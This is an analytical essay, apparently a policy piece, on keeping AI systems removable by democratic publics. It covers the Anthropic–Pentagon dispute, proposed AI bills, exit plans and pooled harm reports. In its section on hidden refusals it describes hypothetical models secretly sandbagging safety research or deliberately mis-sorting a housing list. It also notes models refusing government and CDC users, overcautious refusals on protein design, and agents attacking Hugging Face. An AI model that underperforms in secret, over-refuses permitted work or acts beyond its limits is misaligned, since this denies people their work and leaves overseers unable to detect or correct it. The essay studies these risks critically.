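Punishment matters here because it can compel a company to lift its limits. The agreement with the Pentagon was worth at most $200 million over two years. Anthropic told the court that the measures together could cost it several billion dollars in 2026, at least ten times as much. A company might give up one customer to keep a limit but be unable to afford a penalty of that size. A government that can impose such a penalty can get limits lifted without invoking the Defense Production Act, and it should need the same justification as it would to invoke the Act. Law360's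 *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* reports that Anthropic made a similar argument in its request for a rehearing, saying the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands.

The government could answer that it wanted to protect its systems and didn't care whether Anthropic changed its mind. But Michael was still negotiating with Amodei the day after the designation, which suggests the Pentagon would have taken Claude back on its own terms.

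### Who should decide what the military does with AI?

The government's case for a public override is stronger than its case for the penalties. An officer who plans an operation around an AI system has to know that the system will work. Michael testified that Anthropic's leaders said at a December 2025 meeting that the Pentagon would have to call them in real time if it wanted an exception to one of the bans. If so, an unelected executive might have decided during an attack what American forces could do. The D.C. Circuit's majority wrote of the "deeply sobering prospect" of AI models shutting down unexpectedly and causing operations to fail, according to a Reuters story in Defense News.

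The facts in Lin's order show that some of this worry is unfounded. Anthropic can't change or switch off a model once the military has installed it, and the Pentagon and its cloud providers test each model before using it. But a model can decline a task because of how Anthropic trained it, and the majority noted that this had happened to government users more than once.

Gantt (2026), in *Anthropic's Red Lines Are No Substitute for Public Law*, argues more broadly against private limits, while agreeing with both bans and calling the designation an abuse of power. What the American military may do with AI is a public policy question for almost 350 million people, who can't vote out Anthropic's board. A new board could drop the bans as quietly as the old one adopted them. Gantt also fears that private limits reduce the pressure on Congress. In the 1970s a Senate committee exposed domestic spying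 by the CIA and FBI, and the outrage helped produce the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978. If the Pentagon had accepted Anthropic's terms, voters would have learned less about what the Pentagon wanted to do with AI.

That is a good argument against relying on Anthropic, but it overstates what Anthropic decided, which was the terms for one product. According to Huamani (2026), in *Judge*, OpenAI made its own deal with the Pentagon within hours of the punishment, so the military could still turn to another supplier. A refusal comes much closer to a veto over policy when every supplier refuses, or when only one can do the work, as the National Security Agency found when it had no good replacement for Mythos. Anthropic's refusal was also public, and voters learned more about the government's plans from it than they would have if Anthropic had accepted all lawful uses. This suggests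 that publishing such terms would answer a good part of Gantt's objection.

Hegseth's appeal to democracy is weaker. He wrote that "the Commander-in-Chief and the American people alone" would decide the fate of the armed forces, as though the two were the same. Riker argues that they aren't. An election puts a president in office without showing what voters want done about surveillance, and it leaves the president subject to law. In 1952 President Harry Truman seized most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War, and the Supreme Court ruled that he couldn't do so without authority from Congress.

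A standard of "all lawful uses" may protect such limits less than it seems to, because in secret programmes the executive's own lawyers usually decide what is lawful, and the law may barely cover what AI makes possible. In 2021 the Defense Intelligence Agency told a senator that it bought Americans' phone location data from commercial brokers and didn't think it needed a warrant. An AI system could combine such data into a record of where nearly everyone goes and whom they meet, even if each purchase was legal. This seems to me the best argument for Anthropic's position on surveillance, and it is also an argument for changing the law.

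Gantt wants Congress to do that. Legislation would have clear advantages over a contract, because it could bind the Pentagon whichever supplier it used and voters can dismiss legislators who get it wrong. Legislators' preferences can cycle too, so a statute wouldn't express the popular will, but the removal view doesn't require it to. A statute that forbade a use would also be easier to justify than one that forced every AI company to sell without limits, for the reasons that applied to K.

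Congress may take years to act, however, and Gantt thinks that in the meantime the appearance of protection is more dangerous than visibly having none. Under that approach, the people under surveillance suffer the harm until everyone else gets angry enough. The company could protect some of them, without claiming to settle the question, by setting a public limit and promising to give it up once Congress had legislated.

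### Limits that protect removal itself

The next Congress can repeal any ordinary statute, and someone who holds the removal view will usually welcome this. But suppose a city elects a mayor who wants the city's AI systems to delete opponents from the electoral roll, and a majority of voters approve. Once the systems have done it, the voters who want to remove the mayor no longer have enough votes. A limit that prevents AI from helping with this protects the power to remove leaders, on which the removal view rests, so there is a case for keeping it even when a majority wants to lift it.

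Such a limit is entrenched, meaning an ordinary majority can't change it. In *Democracy and Distrust* (1980), the legal scholar John Hart Ely made a related argument that unelected judges should mostly leave policy to elected officials but should step in to keep the political process open, because officials can't be trusted to protect their opponents' chances. Germany's constitution goes further and forbids amendments that would abolish its basic democratic principles.

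One objection is that whoever interprets the limit probably won't be elected. A rule such as "Don't help to rig an election" can be hard to apply to an actual order. Every city has to keep its electoral roll current by removing people who have died or moved away. An order to delete 4,000 names could be routine maintenance or a purge, depending on how carefully officials matched the records. The developer has to guess at such cases in advance, the model has to respond to the actual order, and a court may review the response months later. Voters choose neither the developer nor, in many countries, the judges. The philosopher Jeremy Waldron has argued that when citizens disagree about rights, they should settle the matter by voting rather than hand it to a court.

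Interpreters can also remove the limit they are supposed to protect. Honduras's 1982 constitution banned presidents from serving again and prohibited amending the ban. In 2012 the Honduran Congress, led by Juan Orlando Hernández, dismissed four of the five judges who heard constitutional cases. In 2015 the court set the ban aside, and Hernández, by then president, won a disputed re-election in 2017.

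The vaguer a limit is, the more power its interpreter gets. A precise limit rules out a few options and leaves voters free to choose among the rest, while a vague one gives the interpreter something like the veto that let the mayor steer the city from one housing system to another when preferences cycled. So the list of limits should be short and should name acts that someone can check, such as changing vote counts or locking a newly elected official out of the city's computers.

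It also helps if the interpreter can only refuse. When a model wrongly refuses to clean up the electoral roll, clerks can do the job by hand and the city can complain to the developer or a court. But if it wrongly helps with a purge, some of the people with most reason to complain will have lost their votes. I think the objection loses most of its force when the list is short and people can still do the work themselves. It is much stronger against a long list of values that a company has decided no majority can override.

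Anthropic's two bans only partly belong on the short list. A government that can watch all its critics can stop them from organising, and a government with autonomous weapons needs fewer soldiers who might disobey an illegal order. But the weapons ban also covers attacks on enemy ships on the other side of the world, which have little to do with American elections. Anthropic's stated reason for that ban was that models were not reliable enough, and this reason should no longer apply if they become so. Such a limit should come with a test for lifting it, which an entrenched limit by definition lacks.

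### Harm that nobody can undo

Some limits unrelated to elections still guard against mistakes that voters couldn't correct. Removal gives the public a chance to correct mistakes, so it is most useful when they are reversible.

Suppose lifting a limit has a 70% chance of bringing benefits worth 10 a year and a 30% chance of doing harm worth 50 a year. The public cares about the next ten years and would notice any harm after one. If it can then restore the limit, lifting the limit is worth 0.7 × 100 − 0.3 × 50 = 55. If it can't, lifting the limit is worth 0.7 × 100 − 0.3 × 500 = −80. In this example, the public should lift the limit only if it can restore it later.

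K's refusal to predict who will fall behind on the rent is like the first case, because the council could try the predictions for a year, compare them with what tenants paid, and stop. A limit on helping people make biological weapons is like the second, because nobody can recall the instructions once a model has given them out. A public could reasonably lift limits of the first kind by an ordinary vote and make the second kind very hard to lift.

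It is hard to say exactly which limits officials should be able to lift, but the severity of the harm has to count as well as whether the public could stop it. If irreversibility were enough to keep a limit in place, officials could hardly lift any, because nearly every serious harm is irreversible for somebody, including a tenant who loses a home because of a bad prediction. A narrower test asks whether the public could stop the harm from continuing once it noticed. Used alone, that test would let officials lift a limit that guards against a mistaken air strike killing a thousand people, because the strike would be over before anyone could object.

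Keeping a limit can also do irreversible harm. If an air-defence system has to wait for a human decision and the missile arrives first, lifting the limit afterwards won't undo the damage. The D.C. Circuit's majority feared this kind of failure. Outside emergencies, though, keeping a limit is usually easier to reverse than lifting one, because the public can lift it next month but may not be able to restore what it protected. This gives some support to the order of the four demands, with stopping a system the easiest to justify and lifting a limit the hardest. It doesn't support every cautious limit. The models that refused most requests about protein design hindered ordinary biology as well as the dangerous kind.

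### Open and hidden refusals

Anthropic banned military users from using Claude for certain purposes, but the users could have broken those bans. A refusal happens inside the system, when a model declines to carry out an instruction. The same contract dispute can involve both bans and refusals, but a public has to deal with them differently.

In 2025, staff at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the American public health agency, were using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, which refused some of their prompts. According to Lin's order, Anthropic then worked with the agency and outside partners so that staff could use the model for their work, and nothing suggests the CDC was unhappy with the outcome. This looks like a small example of contestation working as it should, because the staff could see that Claude had refused, had somebody to complain to, and got the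 result changed. The government's lawyers later repeatedly cited the episode against Anthropic.

None of that is possible when a model hides its refusal. A model with ethical objections to some safety research might do the work badly without telling anyone, instead of declining it. It might abandon a working solution or invent an obstacle. On coding tasks of equal difficulty, it could complete 10% of the items when the work is described as safety research and 16% when it is described as research to make AI more capable.

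The model's objections might be valid. For example, if the work involved teaching other models to evade monitoring, openly refusing could be the right response.

A gap of six percentage points is very hard for a user to notice, because the model fails most items anyway. Suppose a researcher thinks there is an even chance that the model is holding back on a project, and then it fails an item. A model that is holding back fails 90% of the time and one that is trying fails 84% of the time, so the probability that it is holding back rises only to 0.90 / (0.90 + 0.84), or about 52%. If items succeed or fail independently, the researcher would need roughly 490 of each kind to have an 80% chance of detecting the gap at the usual level of statistical significance, and would have to suspect the problem in the first place.

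An open refusal gives the researcher the same information at once. They can dispute it, give the work to another model or a colleague, or decide the project was a bad idea. After a hidden refusal, they may conclude that a promising safety technique doesn't work and drop it.

In the city, a hidden refusal would do political harm. Suppose the council adopts a rule that gives priority to families who have waited longest, and K's training has led it to object to the rule. If K refuses openly, the council can reconsider, hand the list to staff or replace K. If K instead deliberately sorts the list slightly wrongly, residents will see families waiting too long and blame the housing officers, the rule or the council, which they might vote out. K would have overridden an elected council without anyone knowing there was a decision to contest. In the earlier formula, a hidden refusal raises both the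 chance that voters overlook the real fault (m) and the chance that they blame somebody innocent (f).

Soldiers, like AI systems, can refuse an order openly or secretly. A soldier who openly refuses to fire may face a court martial, which can examine the order itself, and the officer can meanwhile assign someone else. If the soldier deliberately misses instead, the officer sees only that the unit shoots badly and doesn't learn that anyone refused.

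The Pentagon's lawyers had a similar fear about Anthropic, telling Lin that the company could "preemptively and surreptitiously alter the behavior of the model in advance" to suit its own moral judgements. Lin saw no sign that Anthropic would, and its record of stating its objections openly suggests otherwise. But Lin also noted in the August order that models like Claude can diverge from the goals of the people who trained them, so a model might hold back without its developer's instruction or knowledge. Huamani reports that the Justice Department also argued that AI models are "so staggeringly enormous and opaque" that the Pentagon can't evaluate them like a piece of hardware. If so, the same problem applies to every supplier, and even a supplier's agreement to all lawful uses doesn't guarantee that its model has no hidden refusals.

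Open refusals leave the public in control as long as someone else can do the work and the model, as corrigibility requires, doesn't resist being replaced or retrained. The model can then withhold its own help without deciding the outcome. Once there are no trained staff or other suitable models left to do the work, even an open refusal becomes a veto.

An officer whose system refuses a task during an attack has no time to appeal, so the officer needs to know beforehand what the system will refuse. Developers can publish a list of these refusals, and the military can test the system against it in exercises. Those tests work when a model refuses openly, but they may miss a model that secretly holds back, because it can look like one that isn't very good at the task.

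## What rules would keep AI removable?

The city's right to switch K off is of little use if all its trained housing staff have left. A vote in two years also doesn't help a family that K wrongly refuses next week. Rules made in advance can ease both problems. Useful questions about each rule are who can trigger removal, how fast it works and what it costs.

### How much changes between elections

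METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, tracks their progress by the length of the tasks they can do. It times skilled people on a task and then gives the same task to a model. A model's time horizon, as *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) defines it, is the length of task, in human time, that the model completes half the time. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, reported that this length was doubling about every 3.6 months. If that continued, it would grow by a factor of 2^(t/3.6) in t months:

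| Period | Months | Doublings | Growth in task length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between two elections for Congress | 24 | 6.7 | About 100-fold |
| From the council's vote to the recall in Independence | 6 | 1.7 | 3.2-fold |
| A 90-day wait | 3 | 0.8 | 1.8-fold |

The best public models have reached about 27 hours. A hundredfold rise would take them to 2,700 hours, which is more than a year of full-time work.

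This trend is easy to overinterpret. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that, unlike temperature, AI capability has no scale with equal steps, so a model that can do tasks a hundred times as long isn't a hundred times as capable. The trend is also clearest for tasks whose answers a computer can check. When METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). K also doesn't get better at sorting housing applications unless the company updates it.

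The pace could also change. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, discusses METR's estimate that capabilities at Anthropic are advancing about twice as fast as they did before October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. Over two years, task length would grow about 10,000-fold if its doubling time halved to 1.8 months, but only tenfold if the doubling time doubled to 7.2 months.

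Even at the slowest of these rates, an election is likely to come too late to decide what happens to a particular model. By the time people vote, the developer will probably have replaced it several times. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares political institutions to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a full day to say hello to another tree.

But an election can punish an official for a decision made two years earlier, and an official who expects that has a reason to decide carefully. The deterrence condition doesn't require fast removal. So elections can still control the people who regulate AI, provided those people can themselves act within days or weeks. This doesn't help with irreversible harm.

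### Vetoes and expiry dates

Speed also depends on the default, which is what happens if nobody acts. If 45 of the city's voters want to keep K, 45 want to stop it and 10 abstain, the tie leaves the default in place.

| Rule | The question | Default | Result of a 45–45 vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Veto | Should the city stop K? | K continues | K stays |
| Expiry date | Should the city renew K? | K stops | K goes |

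Replacing a veto with an expiry date means that K's supporters, rather than its opponents, have to assemble a majority, even though nobody's opinion of K has changed.

The default matters more if a proposal needs a majority of all hundred voters. With an expiry date, K would then lapse even if 50 voters supported it and 40 opposed it. With a veto, it would survive even if 40 supported it and 50 opposed it.

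The default may matter most before the vote. The data-centre opponents in Joplin never got a vote because they couldn't collect enough signatures. If the permission had come with an expiry date, the company would have had to organise the campaign instead, and companies are usually better at that than scattered residents.

An expiry date doesn't settle what comes next, however, so the council would still have to name K's replacement before the vote.

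American legislators have long used expiry dates, with mixed results. Congress set 16 surveillance provisions of the Patriot Act to expire at the end of 2005, then made 14 of them permanent in 2006. Its ban on some semi-automatic weapons expired in 2004 because Congress did not renew it. An expiry date can therefore end a protection as well as a dangerous power. In AI policy, Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a June draft that would have overridden state AI laws for three years. States would have regained their powers if Congress did nothing, but by then, at METR's rate, the length of tasks AI can complete would have doubled ten times.

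The main objection to expiry dates for AI systems is that renewal may become a formality. If every clinic in a city depends on a system that expires in December, voters will renew it even if they dislike it. Holding the vote a year before the expiry date would help, because the city would have time to prepare a replacement.

### Amodei's plan

On 30 November 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, which outlines a federal law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and audits, evaluators who work inside AI companies, limits on how fast AI can improve itself, and control over the pace of the most advanced development. He opposes a general pause, which he considers infeasible and likely to let authoritarian states build powerful AI first.

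*AI leaders beg* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports two of the details. Developers would wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to help build the next one, and the government could block training or releases. These work best together because a wait only gives evaluators time to find a problem, and somebody then needs the power to act on it. The 1.8-fold rise for a 90-day wait is probably an overestimate if every developer has to wait, because the rule is meant to slow the doubling itself.

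Under the plan, the government could trigger removal even before a model existed, which would be the earliest veto in any of the proposals. A veto would hurt developers first, and later anyone who had to wait for a useful model, such as a patient who needs a new drug.

David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning rules that serve the interests of the industry they regulate. He argued that big laboratories can afford the fixed costs of compliance but makers of small custom models can't. If testing and audits cost $20 million a year, a company with $20 billion in revenue would spend 0.1% of it on them, and a company with $40 million would spend half.

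This objection should worry anyone who holds the removal view, because rules that drive out small suppliers leave the public with fewer replacements. Congress could answer much of it by applying the rules only to the most powerful models. But VandeHei and Allen point out that safety advocates also worry about smaller models, especially those people can download and strip of safeguards, and this exemption would leave some of those models outside the rules.

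A company can also capture regulation by making it weak. In October, *Politico* published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, judged the draft much weaker than a bill already before Congress and thought it might make stopping the release of a dangerous model legally harder. Amodei's November plan is tougher, but it is still an outline, and its effect as law would depend on the text.

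In September, Sacks made a different complaint, that AI companies don't need Washington's permission to slow down (Bolt (2026), in *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff*). This is partly true, since Anthropic recently delayed the start of training on its next model by six weeks. But at the growth rate METR reports, a rival that kept going would increase the length of tasks its models can complete by about 30% in that time, so no company is likely to wait long alone.

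Parts of the plan already exist in voluntary form. The leading companies signed an accord at the White House on 29 September, and *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that developers have until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors. METR has already tried something similar, getting extensive access to Anthropic to study how much AI was speeding up the company's research. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying that this evidence could help other developers go faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and describe what was missing.

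That is a reasonable way to protect secrets that could make AI more dangerous. But it requires voters to trust METR's judgement and gives METR no power to stop anything. A government evaluator could see the same evidence and pass it to an official who had that power.

### Three bills in Congress

Members of Congress have put forward three serious bills on the most advanced AI. Each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws. Hashim, Irwin and Ford compare them:

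| Bill | Status in early December 2026 | Who tests the models | Main power over them |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (Rep. Lori Trahan) | Revised bill | Independent organisations | Government can block dangerous models, but sets no binding safety standards |
| MONITOR Act (Sen. Adam Schiff) | Announced for introduction on 3 December | Independent organisations | Developers need approval before release |
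| SAFE AI Act (Reps. Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer) | Discussion draft, published on 2 December | Government evaluators inside the companies | Government sets safety standards and can block a release |

Under the MONITOR Act, new models would be blocked until a regulator approved them, so a shortage of staff would delay even harmless models. Under the usual default, where models are allowed unless the government acts to block them, the same shortage would let dangerous models through.

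The SAFE AI Act goes furthest. It would let the regulator limit how fast a developer's models improve and require people to oversee their development. It would also make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against others. A company like Hugging Face, which OpenAI's agents attacked in July, could then sue the developer without waiting for officials to act.

Its weakness is that the commerce secretary could issue emergency orders almost at once, while most of the other measures would take 18 months to start. At METR's rate, task length would double five times in that period, a 32-fold rise. The emergency power could also be easier to misuse if it took effect before the new safety standards were ready. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) promises due process and says the power is for a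 "serious and immediate danger", which is some protection.

None of the three is law, and any bill that the present Congress hasn't passed when it ends on 3 January 2027 will have to be reintroduced. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, found in September that none of the 11 had reached the House floor. A simpler "kill switch" bill from July would let the Department of Homeland Security shut down AI systems capable of "catastrophic harm", according to Law360's *Proposed AI Bill Lets DHS Hit 'Kill Switch' On Risky Systems*. Senator John Kennedy planned to introduce his own kill-switch bill in September, but Stanciuc (2026), in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*, reported that it had no timetable for a vote.

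The most serious objection to all these bills is that a government could use them against its critics. The Pentagon relied on laws about sabotage when it blacklisted Anthropic, but an official with the power to block "dangerous" models wouldn't need to stretch the law so far. The official might fail a company's next model on a test because the company had criticised the president.

One protection is to separate the people who test a model from the official who can stop it. The FRONTIER and MONITOR Acts do this by using independent testers, while the SAFE AI Act relies on the government for both. But independent testers have an incentive to be lenient if the companies pay them. Before the 2008 financial crisis, credit rating agencies gave top ratings to many bad mortgage investments whose sellers were paying them.

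Expiry dates would also help with orders to halt a model. The law could let an official halt a model at once, but end the order after, say, ten days unless the official gave a court written reasons and the court extended it. The June order against Fable 5 lasted about eighteen days, so under this rule the government would have had to justify it to a judge. A judge might struggle to assess a secret technical danger in ten days, and a wrong decision could put a dangerous model back in use. But without a deadline, a mistaken or vindictive order can last as long as the official likes.

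### Exit plans and second suppliers

A city can make its own AI systems easier to remove, without waiting for Congress, by writing an exit plan into the contract before it signs. The plan would require K's company to hand over the housing records in a form that other software can read, keep K running during a changeover, and help the next supplier or the city's staff take over. The city could also keep a few officers to decide 5% of the applications by hand. This would maintain their skills and give the council decisions to compare with K's.

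In the earlier example, K's company could get away with $40 million of harm because replacing K would have cost $50 million. If an exit plan cut that cost to $30 million, voters would have good reason to carry out their threat. The plan could therefore protect residents even if the city never used it.

Having a second supplier also helps keep an AI removable. In 1984 the US Air Force, unhappy with Pratt & Whitney's fighter engines, gave General Electric three quarters of the next year's order. Pratt & Whitney responded with a more reliable engine and better warranties. The Pentagon's removal of Claude also depended on having other suppliers.

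The main objection is cost. In 2011 the Pentagon cancelled a second engine for its F-35 fighter partly because finishing it would have cost nearly $3 billion more. A small city may not be able to afford two housing systems, and two AI suppliers may make the same mistakes. Keeping some trained staff is probably the better use of a small budget, and it is the only one of these measures that gives the S-first voters a real alternative.

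Exit plans can also fail when they are needed. Since January 2025, EU law has required banks to have exit plans for technology that supports their critical functions, but a plan may omit a supplier that nobody knew about, as happened with some Pentagon contractors. The city could find such gaps by switching K off for a week every year. Applications would take longer that week, but the council would learn whether it could still manage without K.

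### Limits on releasing weights

None of these contracts would help with a dangerous open-weight model that people had already copied, so the government would have to act before publication. It could require developers to offer a powerful model as a hosted service for 90 days first, and let them publish the files if outside testers found no serious danger.

OpenAI voluntarily staged the release of GPT-2, an early text generator, in 2019. It published a small version in February and larger ones over the following months while it looked for signs of misuse. It released the full model in November, after finding no strong evidence of misuse. But two researchers from Brown University had already published their own copy of the full model in August. GPT-2 turned out to be fairly harmless, so the delay probably had few benefits or drawbacks. It showed that one developer's restraint achieves less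 when others can do the same work.

A legal limit on publishing open-weight models would bind every developer in the country, but not foreign developers such as DeepSeek. A broad ban would make models easier to remove, but it would also make people more dependent on the companies that host them, and so make those companies harder to remove. That seems worthwhile for a model that could help someone make a biological weapon, but not for one that sorts housing applications. In 2024 the US Commerce Department's telecommunications agency recommended monitoring open-weight models for danger instead of restricting them, and there is no general federal limit on publishing them.

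### Pooling reports of harm

All these powers depend on somebody noticing a problem. Dai and colleagues propose a scheme that would let people affected by an AI system report problems with it. The developer, a customer or an outsider could run the scheme. A hospital might collect its doctors' reports about software that writes up their appointments and find that it often gets medication schedules wrong. A non-profit might collect reports from people a bank had refused loans and find that most of them belonged to one group.

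Their model is the American system for reporting possible side effects of vaccines. In 1999, after the system had received 15 reports of a dangerous bowel obstruction in babies given a new rotavirus vaccine, health officials recommended suspending the vaccine. Each doctor had probably seen only one case, which could have been a coincidence. The manufacturer withdrew the vaccine that October, and later studies confirmed the link.

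Pooling could work the same way for K. Suppose 500 families in one district get refusals, and 2% of refused families normally report a problem. The city would expect 10 reports. If it got 30, and the families hadn't influenced one another, the probability of getting that many by chance would be less than one in a million.

But the families may well have influenced one another, which is the main objection to pooled reports. People report more after a story in the news, and a rival company could organise 20 complaints in an afternoon. The people worst affected may also never report anything, as with many of those who received Robodebt letters. Reports are therefore good evidence that a problem needs investigating, but not of how common it is.

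Dai and colleagues know of no public system of this kind in mainstream use for AI. Social media has sometimes served the same purpose by accident, as when complaints led OpenAI to withdraw a version of GPT-4o. They also describe an analysis of Reddit posts showing that discussion of using ChatGPT for therapy or companionship grew substantially after GPT-4o came out in May 2024. If researchers had been monitoring the posts, they could have spotted the change almost as it happened.

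The scheme is cheap and could be fast, but the administrator could ignore the reports. The city could fix that by requiring an independent inquiry once reports passed a set number, followed by a council vote on whether to keep K. Abiri wants reviews of AI decisions to have published timelines, and a deadline would be useful here too, because a council that liked K could otherwise let the inquiry run for years. An automatic shutdown would be faster, but it would let the rival company get K switched off with its 20 complaints.
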